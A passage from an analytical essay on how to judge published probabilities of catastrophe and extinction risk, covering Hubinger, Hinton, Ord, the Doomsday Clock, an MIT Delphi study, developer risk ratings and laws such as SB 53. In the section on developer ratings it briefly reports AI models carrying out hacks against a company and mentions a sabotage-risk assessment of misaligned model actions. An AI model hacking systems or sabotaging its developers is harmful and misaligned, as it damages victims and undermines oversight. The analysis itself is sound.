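The auditor should spend most of their time on the last step, because even perfect evidence about the first would hardly change the answer. They should also change steps together if those steps might share a cause, since changing them one at a time would have missed the empty tank. For a panel, an equivalent check is to leave out one expert at a time and recalculate the result.

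An auditor also needs to read the experts' reasons carefully. Rae and Alexander point out that people may know things they can't fully put into words, so a judgment without a good explanation isn't necessarily a bad one. The record should label such an estimate as a judgment and name who made it. Otherwise a later analyst may copy the figure into a model, where it looks like a measurement.

Lewis's review called the method sound, but a footnote recorded that Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The footnote was far more useful to readers than a statement that "some members expressed reservations" would have been, because it identified which use of the method divided the group.

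The NRC's guidelines advise teams not to write up preliminary models in detail, because people who have spent weeks defending a model on paper become reluctant to change it. To show what changed and why, organisers need only keep dated copies of the early numbers and a sentence about each revision.

The guidelines also list questions that regulators ask about finished studies. Among the most useful are whether the team seems to have overlooked relevant data, whether it considered rival views fairly, and whether any unresolved reviewer comment could significantly change the result. These questions can reveal mistakes that an auditor would miss by only tracing and reproducing the calculation.

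### Confidential answers and limited time

Publishing each expert's answer under their name can make the estimate worse. An employee of an AI company who believes its product has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe may say 5%, or decline to take part, if the answer will appear beside their name. Analysts who use Cooke's method usually publish the experts' names and employers but not who gave which answer. They can label the answers Expert A, Expert B and so on, and use the same labels for each person's test results and reasons. Readers can then recalculate the result without Expert C, or see whether Expert C was the least well calibrated.

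Replacing names with codes doesn't protect people well in a small field. If a panel has only one virologist, a paragraph about virus shedding identifies its author. The organisers can remove such details from the public version and give the original to a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential. That reviewer should also have the list matching names to codes, to check for conflicts of interest and confirm that the answers came from the people named.

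Some reasoning should not be published, even if its author is willing to sign it. For example, the best argument for a high probability of an engineered pandemic might explain how to make a virus more dangerous. In that case the organisers can describe the event and the broad steps leading to it, and publish the probabilities for each step and a list of what they have withheld and why. Reviewers with permission to see the rest can then publish a signed statement of what they checked, what they could not check and whether they agree. This is less convincing than letting anyone repeat the work, because readers have to trust the reviewers. Someone other than the sponsor should choose the reviewers, and the sponsor should not be able to suppress an unfavourable statement.

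Time is the most common obstacle. The Reactor Safety Study took three years and millions of dollars, and few organisations had the resources to review it properly. SSHAC's levels suggest a sensible compromise of spending more on studies when more depends on the result. According to Hanea and colleagues, a panel of four to ten experts is practical and about 20 questions a day is a reasonable load, though there is little evidence for the figure of 20. With fewer than five experts, one outlier can distort the average. A panel of six could therefore answer ten seed questions and ten questions about a hazard in one day, though the organisers would need considerably longer beforehand to write the questions and the evidence file.

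Someone who gives a probability in an interview can't convene a panel, but can take about an hour to post a dated page that states the event, the deadline, the number, the main reasons and what evidence would change the estimate. Journalists could check that page, and would be less likely to report a ten-year estimate as a four-year one, as may have happened with Hubinger's.

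## What a framework can claim when its method is missing or incomplete

Many published risk estimates come with too little documentation for anyone to check how they were produced, but readers must still decide how much to believe and what they can safely repeat. An estimate may be a percentage from an interview, an entry in a book's table, a word in a company's report or the time on the Doomsday Clock. A framework, as used here, is any published scheme that assigns ratings, ranks or probabilities to large-scale risks. What its authors can claim depends on what they have disclosed and tested.

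### Five levels of documentation

| What the authors provide | Claims it supports | Claims it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A bare number or rating | The authors hold this view and think the danger deserves attention | Other people with the same evidence would agree |
| A number with reasons | How the harm could happen, and which assumptions a critic should dispute | The reasons lead to this number and not to one three times as large |
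| A documented survey | How opinion varied among those who answered and, if organisers repeat the question, how the answers changed | The whole profession thinks this, or the danger is this large |
| Structured elicitation | What a chosen panel concluded after a set procedure, and where it still disagreed | The panel's probabilities are calibrated |
| A method tested against outcomes | The method is calibrated on questions like those in the test | It is accurate about very different events, including extinction |

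The order reflects how much a reader can check. A well-informed guess may still be closer to the truth than a careful survey.

Authors who state no method can report what they believe, describe pathways to disaster and call for attention. They can't claim to be calibrated, because that takes a record of many scored forecasts. They also can't claim to have measured a trend. If an author's estimate rises from 10% one year to 20% the next, the danger may have doubled, or the author may have read a frightening paper or begun to count a wider range of outcomes.

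Anyone who gives a figure without stating the event, deadline and conditions it applies to can't claim that it is a forecast or that it is comparable with anyone else's.

### Hubinger's "greater than 10%"

Evan Hubinger posted his estimate on 9 September 2026, after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in protest. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His reason was that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than people to do what people intend) and was not clearly on track to find one. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, his main worry was AI that improves itself.

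This estimate comes with brief reasons. A critic can dispute how fast AI will improve itself, or whether researchers will find a plan in time. But the reasons don't explain why the answer is "above 10%" rather than "above 1%" or "above 50%".

The post is closer to a forecast than most such statements, because the death of all humans within ten years is a definite event with a deadline. But "greater than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%. If humanity survives, a forecast of 11% would have a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 90% would have a score of 0.81, so nobody could say how accurate he had been.

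Some of the press coverage made the estimate look more precise, or more testable, than it was. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omitted "greater than", and the article's summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in the quoted post. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included a joke that the figure was slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. Anyone can check playoff odds against each season's results, but no such record exists for Hubinger's estimate.

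Jake Gold, a software engineer, thinks Hubinger should not have given a number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence, when no such evidence exists. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but considers it irresponsible to publish such an alarming one without data.

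Gold is probably right about how listeners interpret the number. His other complaint, that Hubinger left college only in 2019, is weaker, because experience has poorly predicted how well experts do on test questions. Gold would prefer researchers to describe the danger without a probability, but readers would then have to guess whether "a serious risk" meant one in 10,000 or one in three. Sherman Kent found the same problem with "serious possibility". Researchers would do better to keep the number, call it a personal estimate and explain it more fully.

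### Hinton's account of his own number

NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that in the BBC interview where Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He was uncertain because humanity has never created beings smarter than itself. That is a good reason for a wide range, but that range could extend below 1% as well as far above 10%.

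Hinton has given similar probabilities for different events. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he put the risk of "catastrophic harm" at 10–20% and said this was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. In October he gave the Guardian the same range for human extinction within the next few decades, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). If he also believes that extinction has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, at least half the risk over those decades must fall in the first one. He may believe that, but more likely he did not intend the figures to be consistent with each other.

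Hinton's explanation in the Guardian interview supports the second reading. He said he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He gave a number to show that the risk was like that of a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which people would refuse to get into. The Chinese article's headline nevertheless states the 10–20% probability of extinction as fact. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. He uses the number to call for attention, which doesn't require a method.

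Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's estimate by saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Hinton largely agrees, having told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess". But Huang has also said that there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. That is a much stronger claim, and it has no published method either. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because the danger Hinton describes could come after 2030. Hinton also says that Huang has a financial interest in selling more chips.

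International Business Times Australia puts four estimates side by side and describes them as "different numbers on the same claim".

| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | All humans die | Within a decade |
| Hinton | About 10% | All humans die | Within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | "Civilizational catastrophe" | None given |
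| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Near certainty | Everyone dies | If developers build superhuman AI with present methods |

All four men believe the claim in question, that the current course of AI development is unsafe, but the numbers are not comparable. Many people could survive a civilisational catastrophe, and Yudkowsky could consistently give extinction this decade a low probability if he expected governments to stop superhuman AI from being built.

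### Ord's table in *The Precipice*

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known table of existential risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The table gives his own estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years.

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
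| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All sources | 1 in 6 |

Ord says in the book that the figures are not fully objective or precise and are meant to show the right order of magnitude. He thinks each could easily be three times too high or too low. The table therefore supports some rankings but not others. AI could be 3% and engineered pandemics 10%, which would reverse their order. But the estimate for AI is 100,000 times the one for asteroids, so errors of that size could not reverse their order.

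If the risks were independent, Ord's estimates for the individual risks would imply about an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is close to his total of one in six. This shows only that his estimates are consistent with each other, not that they are accurate.

The Precipice gives reasons for the estimates in its table, explaining each hazard at length, and some of those reasons lead to a number. In an interview, Ord described his figure for AI as roughly a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive the transition. A reader who thinks the second figure should be 5% can work out that the result would fall from 10% to 2.5%. But Ord had no such calculation for "unforeseen" risks, so his estimate of one in 30 can only be a judgment.

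Ord also assumed that people might start to take these dangers seriously, and wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. Beard, Rowe and Fox read estimates in this field as assuming business as usual, so comparing Ord's table with others on that basis would make him seem less worried than he is.

In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Other people can't update his table of estimates from the direction of these changes alone, because they don't know how much evidence it would take to move one of his estimates from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

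### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by researchers who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has used a clock since 1947 to rate how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 it moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest ever. The *Bulletin* publishes its reasons for each decision, but the rating has no defined event, deadline or probability.

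The *Bulletin* calls the clock a metaphor and says it is not a forecasting tool. It compares its work to that of a doctor, who makes a diagnosis by weighing test results together with things that are harder to measure. On that account, the four-second move from 89 to 85 means the people who set the clock thought the situation had worsened over the year. It doesn't mean the risk rose by about 5%, even though the number of seconds fell by about that much.

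Comparisons over decades are even less secure. The artist who drew the first clock, Martyl Langsdorf, put it at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. For many years the magazine's editor alone decided when to move the hands, but a board of experts now decides. The clock originally concerned nuclear weapons, but the *Bulletin* has since added climate change, biological threats and AI. A graph of all the settings would therefore mix changes in the danger with changes in who set the clock and which threats they considered.

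The clock also stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the most dangerous weeks of the nuclear era. The crisis was over before the editor could have responded. In 1963 he moved the clock back to 12 minutes because of a treaty limiting nuclear tests. These settings were reasonable for a magazine commenting on the general direction of world affairs, but an analyst using the clock as a record of nuclear danger would find no sign of the crisis.

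### Auditing the study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, gives readers far more of its method to check. It describes a three-round Delphi process covering 24 categories of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards.

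| Record | What the team discloses | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | At least two years in a relevant role, or three substantive contributions | Some experts nominated themselves |
| Response | 163 of 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey | Those who were more worried may have been keener to answer |
| Who rated what | Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know, giving 34 to 163 people per risk | No risk has ratings from all 272 |
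| Rounds | September, October and November 2025; 214 people completed all three | The form showed people their earlier answers already filled in, which may have discouraged changes |
| Sponsor | Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design | Two of its employees are among the paper's authors |
| Data | Public, according to the team | The team reports answers only in aggregate, so outsiders can't see which experts gave the high ones |

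Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10% under business as usual. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. At most 120 experts could have rated that category. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, so changing one of their answers from zero to 100% would have raised the average for that category by about three percentage points.

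Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that the values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose 10% as a convenient level for comparing the risks, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some of them across it. That makes the count of 18 uncertain, as does sampling error. The estimate for false information, for example, is 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 10%.

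Defining a catastrophe was also difficult. The scale covers ten kinds of harm and puts global authoritarian rule in the same top category as one million deaths. The team concedes that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a trial because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, so the scale has no category for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

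The study reports that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards, which doesn't fit well with its own caveats. One of the 24 is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The severity scale had no suitable category for this risk, experts struggled to interpret the question, and the team left the risk out of its main charts. The claim should therefore cover 23 risks.

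The study also says that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and cites guidance from two American agencies, including rules for dam safety. Engineers can estimate a dam's probability of failure partly from records of other dams. A regulator may apply the same limit to experts' beliefs about AI, but needs an argument for doing so.

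Because its method is documented, this study belongs in the structured elicitation row of the table. It supports the claim that selected specialists, asked in late 2025 and shown one another's ratings and reasons, gave high average probabilities to catastrophic harm from most of these risks. It is also good evidence of which risks they judged worst, although the wording of the question affected those results too. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their three main concerns, but 20th when the relevant specialists rated severity.

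### How two news reports treated the caveats

Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* says that the figure of 18 risks assumes business as usual. It also says that the percentages are collective judgments, not precise forecasts, and can't be added together because the risks overlap. These caveats make readers unlikely to misuse the results.

IDM mentions neither point. It leaves the business-as-usual condition out of its main claim and describes Delphi as a technique "built for forecasting". It also says that "modelling" safeguards lowered every risk, when the experts had only given a second set of judgments. IDM repeats the study's statement that the 2022 forecasting tournament put extinction by AI at about 3%, without adding that the superforecasters' median was far lower.

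Both outlets attribute comments by individual panellists to the study. For example, Qazinform writes "the study says" before a prediction that cyberattacks will be a permanent part of AI risk. One anonymous expert made that prediction, and Saeri and colleagues quoted it to illustrate the panel's reasoning. Neither outlet says that each expert rated only some of the risks, so readers will probably assume that every percentage is based on ratings from all 272 experts.

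### Do the 18 risks fit together?

The team did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution readers not to infer a high probability from the 18 separate figures, because the outcomes are probably correlated. The figures still set a minimum. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

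1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

The figure would be about 93% with the published values for the five most severe risks, 10% for each of the other 13, and 5% for the remaining six.

At the other extreme, suppose the risks overlap completely, so that the less likely catastrophes happen only when the most likely one does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities, which is the largest of the 24 risks. No correlation between the risks can make it lower, because a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities already counts as at least one. Anyone who accepts every average in the study must therefore believe that AI has at least a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Individual experts may not believe this, since different groups rated different risks.

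The median answers in the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel imply about a 15.5% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi threshold is the same for damage but 20,000 times higher for deaths, and its deadline is slightly earlier. The panel's figure should therefore be higher than the Delphi minimum, but it is lower.

| Difference | Delphi study | Expert panel |
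|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | Ten, including loss of privacy and democratic collapse | Deaths and financial damage |
| Timing of harm | Anything over five years | A single event |
| Policy | No new AI-specific safeguards | No condition |
| Summary figure | Mean | Median |

Each of these differences could explain some or all of the gap. A global loss of privacy might count as catastrophic in the Delphi study without killing anyone or costing $100 billion. Fraud that cost $20 billion a year would reach the financial threshold in five years, but it would not be a single event.

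The policy assumption has the clearest effect. With pragmatic safeguards, the highest average in the Delphi study falls to 12%, below the panel's 15.5%. The panel's experts were free to expect some safeguards, so their answer could reasonably lie between the two Delphi scenarios. Using the mean instead of the median could have an equally large effect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median.

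The two results are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For an estimate of 21.5%, any figure from about 2% to 100% would meet that standard. Asking the same experts about the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been much more informative.

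### When a developer says "low"

AI companies more often describe risk in words than in percentages. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and dangers, with each major release. It changed its risk rating from "very low" in its July 2026 card to "low" in its September card. In ordinary English, that change expresses more concern, but how much more depends on what the words mean.

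System cards also describe different models at different times, so a higher rating may mean that the newer model is more dangerous, or that the assessors have learned something that would have changed their view of the older model too. For example, CBS News reports that, within weeks of the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic acknowledged that its own AI tools had carried out hacks. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could rate the July model again using September's evidence and standards. If that model still rated "very low", the increase would be due to the new model.

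In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic rated the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible." It supported this rating with evidence about the model's goals and abilities, a description of the company's monitoring, and an analysis of specific ways the model could cause harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the arguments. Outsiders could examine the reasoning, but they could not calculate a probability from it or test the rating against outcomes.

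Outside review is not guaranteed for later models. CBS News says that in September Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1, then its latest model, with security bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. Outside researchers can still criticise a company's published argument, but they can't repeat its tests without access to the model.

A rating of "low" is compatible with Hubinger's "greater than 10%". Financial Express notes that he also considered the risk from currently available models low, and his estimate concerned systems developers might build over the next decade. Anyone who quotes either statement needs to say which systems it covers.

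### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from risks such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. They can express an estimate as a probability distribution or as a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical".

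The code requires more detail about the reasoning. Developers have to define levels of risk in advance, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level, stating their assumptions and uncertainties. They report their analysis of each model to the EU's AI Office. The public may see much less, because developers need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

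California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts more emphasis on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models (the models trained with the most computing power) must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why.

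Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a numerical probability or a test of the method against outcomes, so a developer can comply by giving a rating and reasons. Differing definitions also limit what readers can compare. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. That financial threshold is a hundredth of the Delphi study's, so a "catastrophic risk" in a Californian disclosure may be one that the study's experts would have classed as severe.

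SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation and an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer called a risk "low" without defining the word, regulators would have difficulty proving the statement false. A developer that defined "low" as less than one chance in 1,000 a year would give regulators a claim they could dispute, and so might take on more legal risk than a competitor that left the word undefined.

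## When an estimate that cannot be scored is useful for a decision

A regulator who reads that a model's risk is "low", or that experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, still has to decide what to do, and can either use the untested estimate or ignore it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore untested estimates of the chance of extinction by AI.

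### The case against using these numbers in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, argues that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. Someone who offers odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because nobody has to act on them. But a government that stops companies from releasing open AI models, which anyone can download, sets back people who had plans for those models, so it owes them a justification that doesn't depend on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. If that justification is a probability, the government has to explain where the probability came from.

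A forecaster could base an estimate on past cases. Car insurers do this well enough, although their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Political events are harder, but an analyst in 2015 could still have treated Greece's possible exit from the eurozone as one of many failed negotiations. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Trend lines don't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that a line fitted to them would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

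A theory could replace the missing cases, as it partly does for asteroids. Physicists can calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture, and they can estimate from thousands of small impacts how often a large one should occur. With AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and we have no comparable theory of either.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Individual estimates differed even more. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published chart. The written reasons contained speculation anyone might offer, such as that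 AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Yet people tend to trust a number more than a sentence, because most of the numbers they see come from a tested method.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record could justify such an estimate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it would take about a hundred million.

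Those totals depend heavily on the design of the test. If both people answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, the more accurate one would gain an average of 0.0025 logarithmic points per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A 95% chance of finishing ahead would take only (1.645 × 0.05/0.0025)², or roughly 1,100 questions. Forecasts of rare but ordinary events, such as factory fires, could therefore reveal that someone habitually exaggerates small risks. This mostly answers the objection about sample size, but not the one about reference classes, because such events are so unlike extinction.

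Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They mention reasons why estimates might be too low but set them aside. They say that advocates use high estimates to argue for restrictions, so the burden of addressing possible bias falls on the advocates.

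When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026, they wrote in a new preface that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They also made clear that their objection was limited. AI as Normal Technology accepts that "being quantitative about forecasts is good" in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They want governments to use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Since the panel's questions also cover AI catastrophes, the dispute is more about what governments may do with such estimates than about whether researchers should ask for them.

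### What the defenders reply

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues for stating probabilities as numbers. Suppose engineers conclude that people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each. Giving a number doesn't imply more knowledge than using a word does, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

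Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They disagree with him about relying on those probabilities. Alexander's best example is the forecasting team Samotsvety, whose estimate that an American president had a 17% chance of impeachment would be useful to an oil trader because events that the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. Nobody can say the same of its estimates of extinction. Alexander therefore shows that a percentage expresses an opinion more clearly, but people still need some other reason to rely on that opinion.

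Another reply is that a government that does nothing has also made a decision. If a measure is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 0.2%, a government that rejects it is acting as though the probability is lower, the measure is less effective or the harm is smaller than advocates claim. Unless the government states some numbers, the public can't tell which claim it disputes.

The implied number isn't necessarily a belief, however. A jury that considers a defendant 70% likely to be guilty should still acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case. Narayanan and Kapoor place a similar burden on people who want to restrict AI. Their position is coherent, but it favors the people a restriction would harm over the people a catastrophe would kill, who haven't consented to the risk either. A government can't decide how to divide the burden from a probability alone.

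Refusing to give numbers can also hide disagreement. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower, cite this as evidence that people misunderstand such numbers. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, they might have thought she agreed with them.

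In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock accept that forecasting accuracy may fall to chance over long periods. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who revise their beliefs quickly over one to five years and so help governments make small, timely changes. They also warn that numbers alone persuade few people, and that policymakers want to know what to do now. Narayanan and Kapoor support a similar kind of forecasting, but Karger and his colleagues would also ask about extinction and use reciprocal scoring to get feedback sooner.

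### Morgan's conditions for asking experts

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has asked experts for probabilities on subjects from climate change to the cost of small nuclear reactors. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he says that their judgments can be a valuable addition to other evidence for public policy. In the slides of a talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he says that elicitation makes sense when a decision has to be made before the research could be done, but that it should not be a cheap alternative to research.

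There must also be people who can predict the outcome, which takes more than knowing a lot about the subject. Morgan becomes more doubtful that such people exist as questions move from well-tested science towards outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave.

He wants probabilities instead of words, and his evidence shows even wider disagreement about what words mean than Sherman Kent's did. When members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on "likely", the lowest probabilities they would accept for it differed by four orders of magnitude. Some would have called an event "likely" at a probability that others considered "not likely".

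Morgan chooses experts to represent all the main schools of thought, and usually prefers to show the range of their answers instead of combining them. He also expects the experts to be overconfident. In 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in total, the uncertainty ranges people gave were consistently too narrow. Physicists make the same mistake. For over two decades, the uncertainty range around the recommended value for the speed of light did not include the best value known today.

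Extinction by AI meets Morgan's condition about timing, because governments are already making decisions about AI. It is much less clear that anyone has expertise in predicting the later steps toward extinction, which depend on how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous system. Under a strict application of Morgan's conditions, a government could use expert estimates for some steps in the chain and reject the same experts' estimate for the whole chain.

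### A threshold for acting

Whether a government needs a precise estimate depends on what it is considering. Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*. If the probability without the measure is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *prL*. It is worth its cost if *prL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

Let *L* be 100,000 units and *r* be 10%. The two medians from the tournament then give these answers:

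| Cost of the measure | Threshold | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20/(0.1 × 100,000) = 0.2% | Act | Act |
| 100 | 100/(0.1 × 100,000) = 1% | Don't act | Act |

A government can adopt the cheaper measure without deciding whether the experts or the superforecasters are right, because both estimates justify it. The decision depends on which estimate is right only for the more expensive measure, which is justified if the risk is at least 1%. Even then, the government doesn't have to be sure. If it thinks either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is correct, it should act when it gives the experts' estimate at least a (1 − 0.38)/(3 − 0.38), or 24%, chance of being correct.

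Here *p* has to be the probability without the measure, because a low estimate that already assumes a response can't justify doing nothing. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that this baseline is clear for AI, because companies would try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons even without the measure.

The threshold is as sensitive to *r* as to the cost. If the cheaper measure removed only 1% of the risk, its threshold would rise to 2%, and the two groups would disagree about it. A measure can also increase the risk. If it had a 60% chance of reducing the risk by 10% and a 40% chance of increasing it by 10%, the average reduction would be 2% and the threshold 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, in which case no value of *p* could justify restrictions on these grounds. Another reader asked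 how they could be confident about that while saying that nobody can estimate the risk. That is a fair question, and it also applies to advocates of restrictions.

The loss is harder to agree on, because some people would include everyone who might ever be born. If that makes *L* a thousand times larger, the threshold for the more expensive measure falls from 1% to 0.001%, and nobody's estimate affects the decision anymore. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. With a large enough *L*, a government could justify both speeding AI up and slowing it down, as long as each had some tiny chance of saving humanity. An analyst who counts future generations should therefore also report the result without them.

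It is easy to do this arithmetic without noticing whether it assumes an absolute or a relative reduction in risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of an institute that hopes to use mathematics to make AI safer. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, they would save about 31,000 lives in expectation if that risk is 0.38%, and about 250,000 if it is 3%.

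Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. The version of the claim in percentage points limits what he can believe about the risk, even though it seems not to require a particular view. If the risk were 0.12%, mathematicians would have to eliminate five-sixths of it to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

### Comparing safeguards

Experts can help estimate *r* as well as *p*. In the survey about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, the specialists also judged how much safeguards would help. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives their estimates for 2028.

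| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

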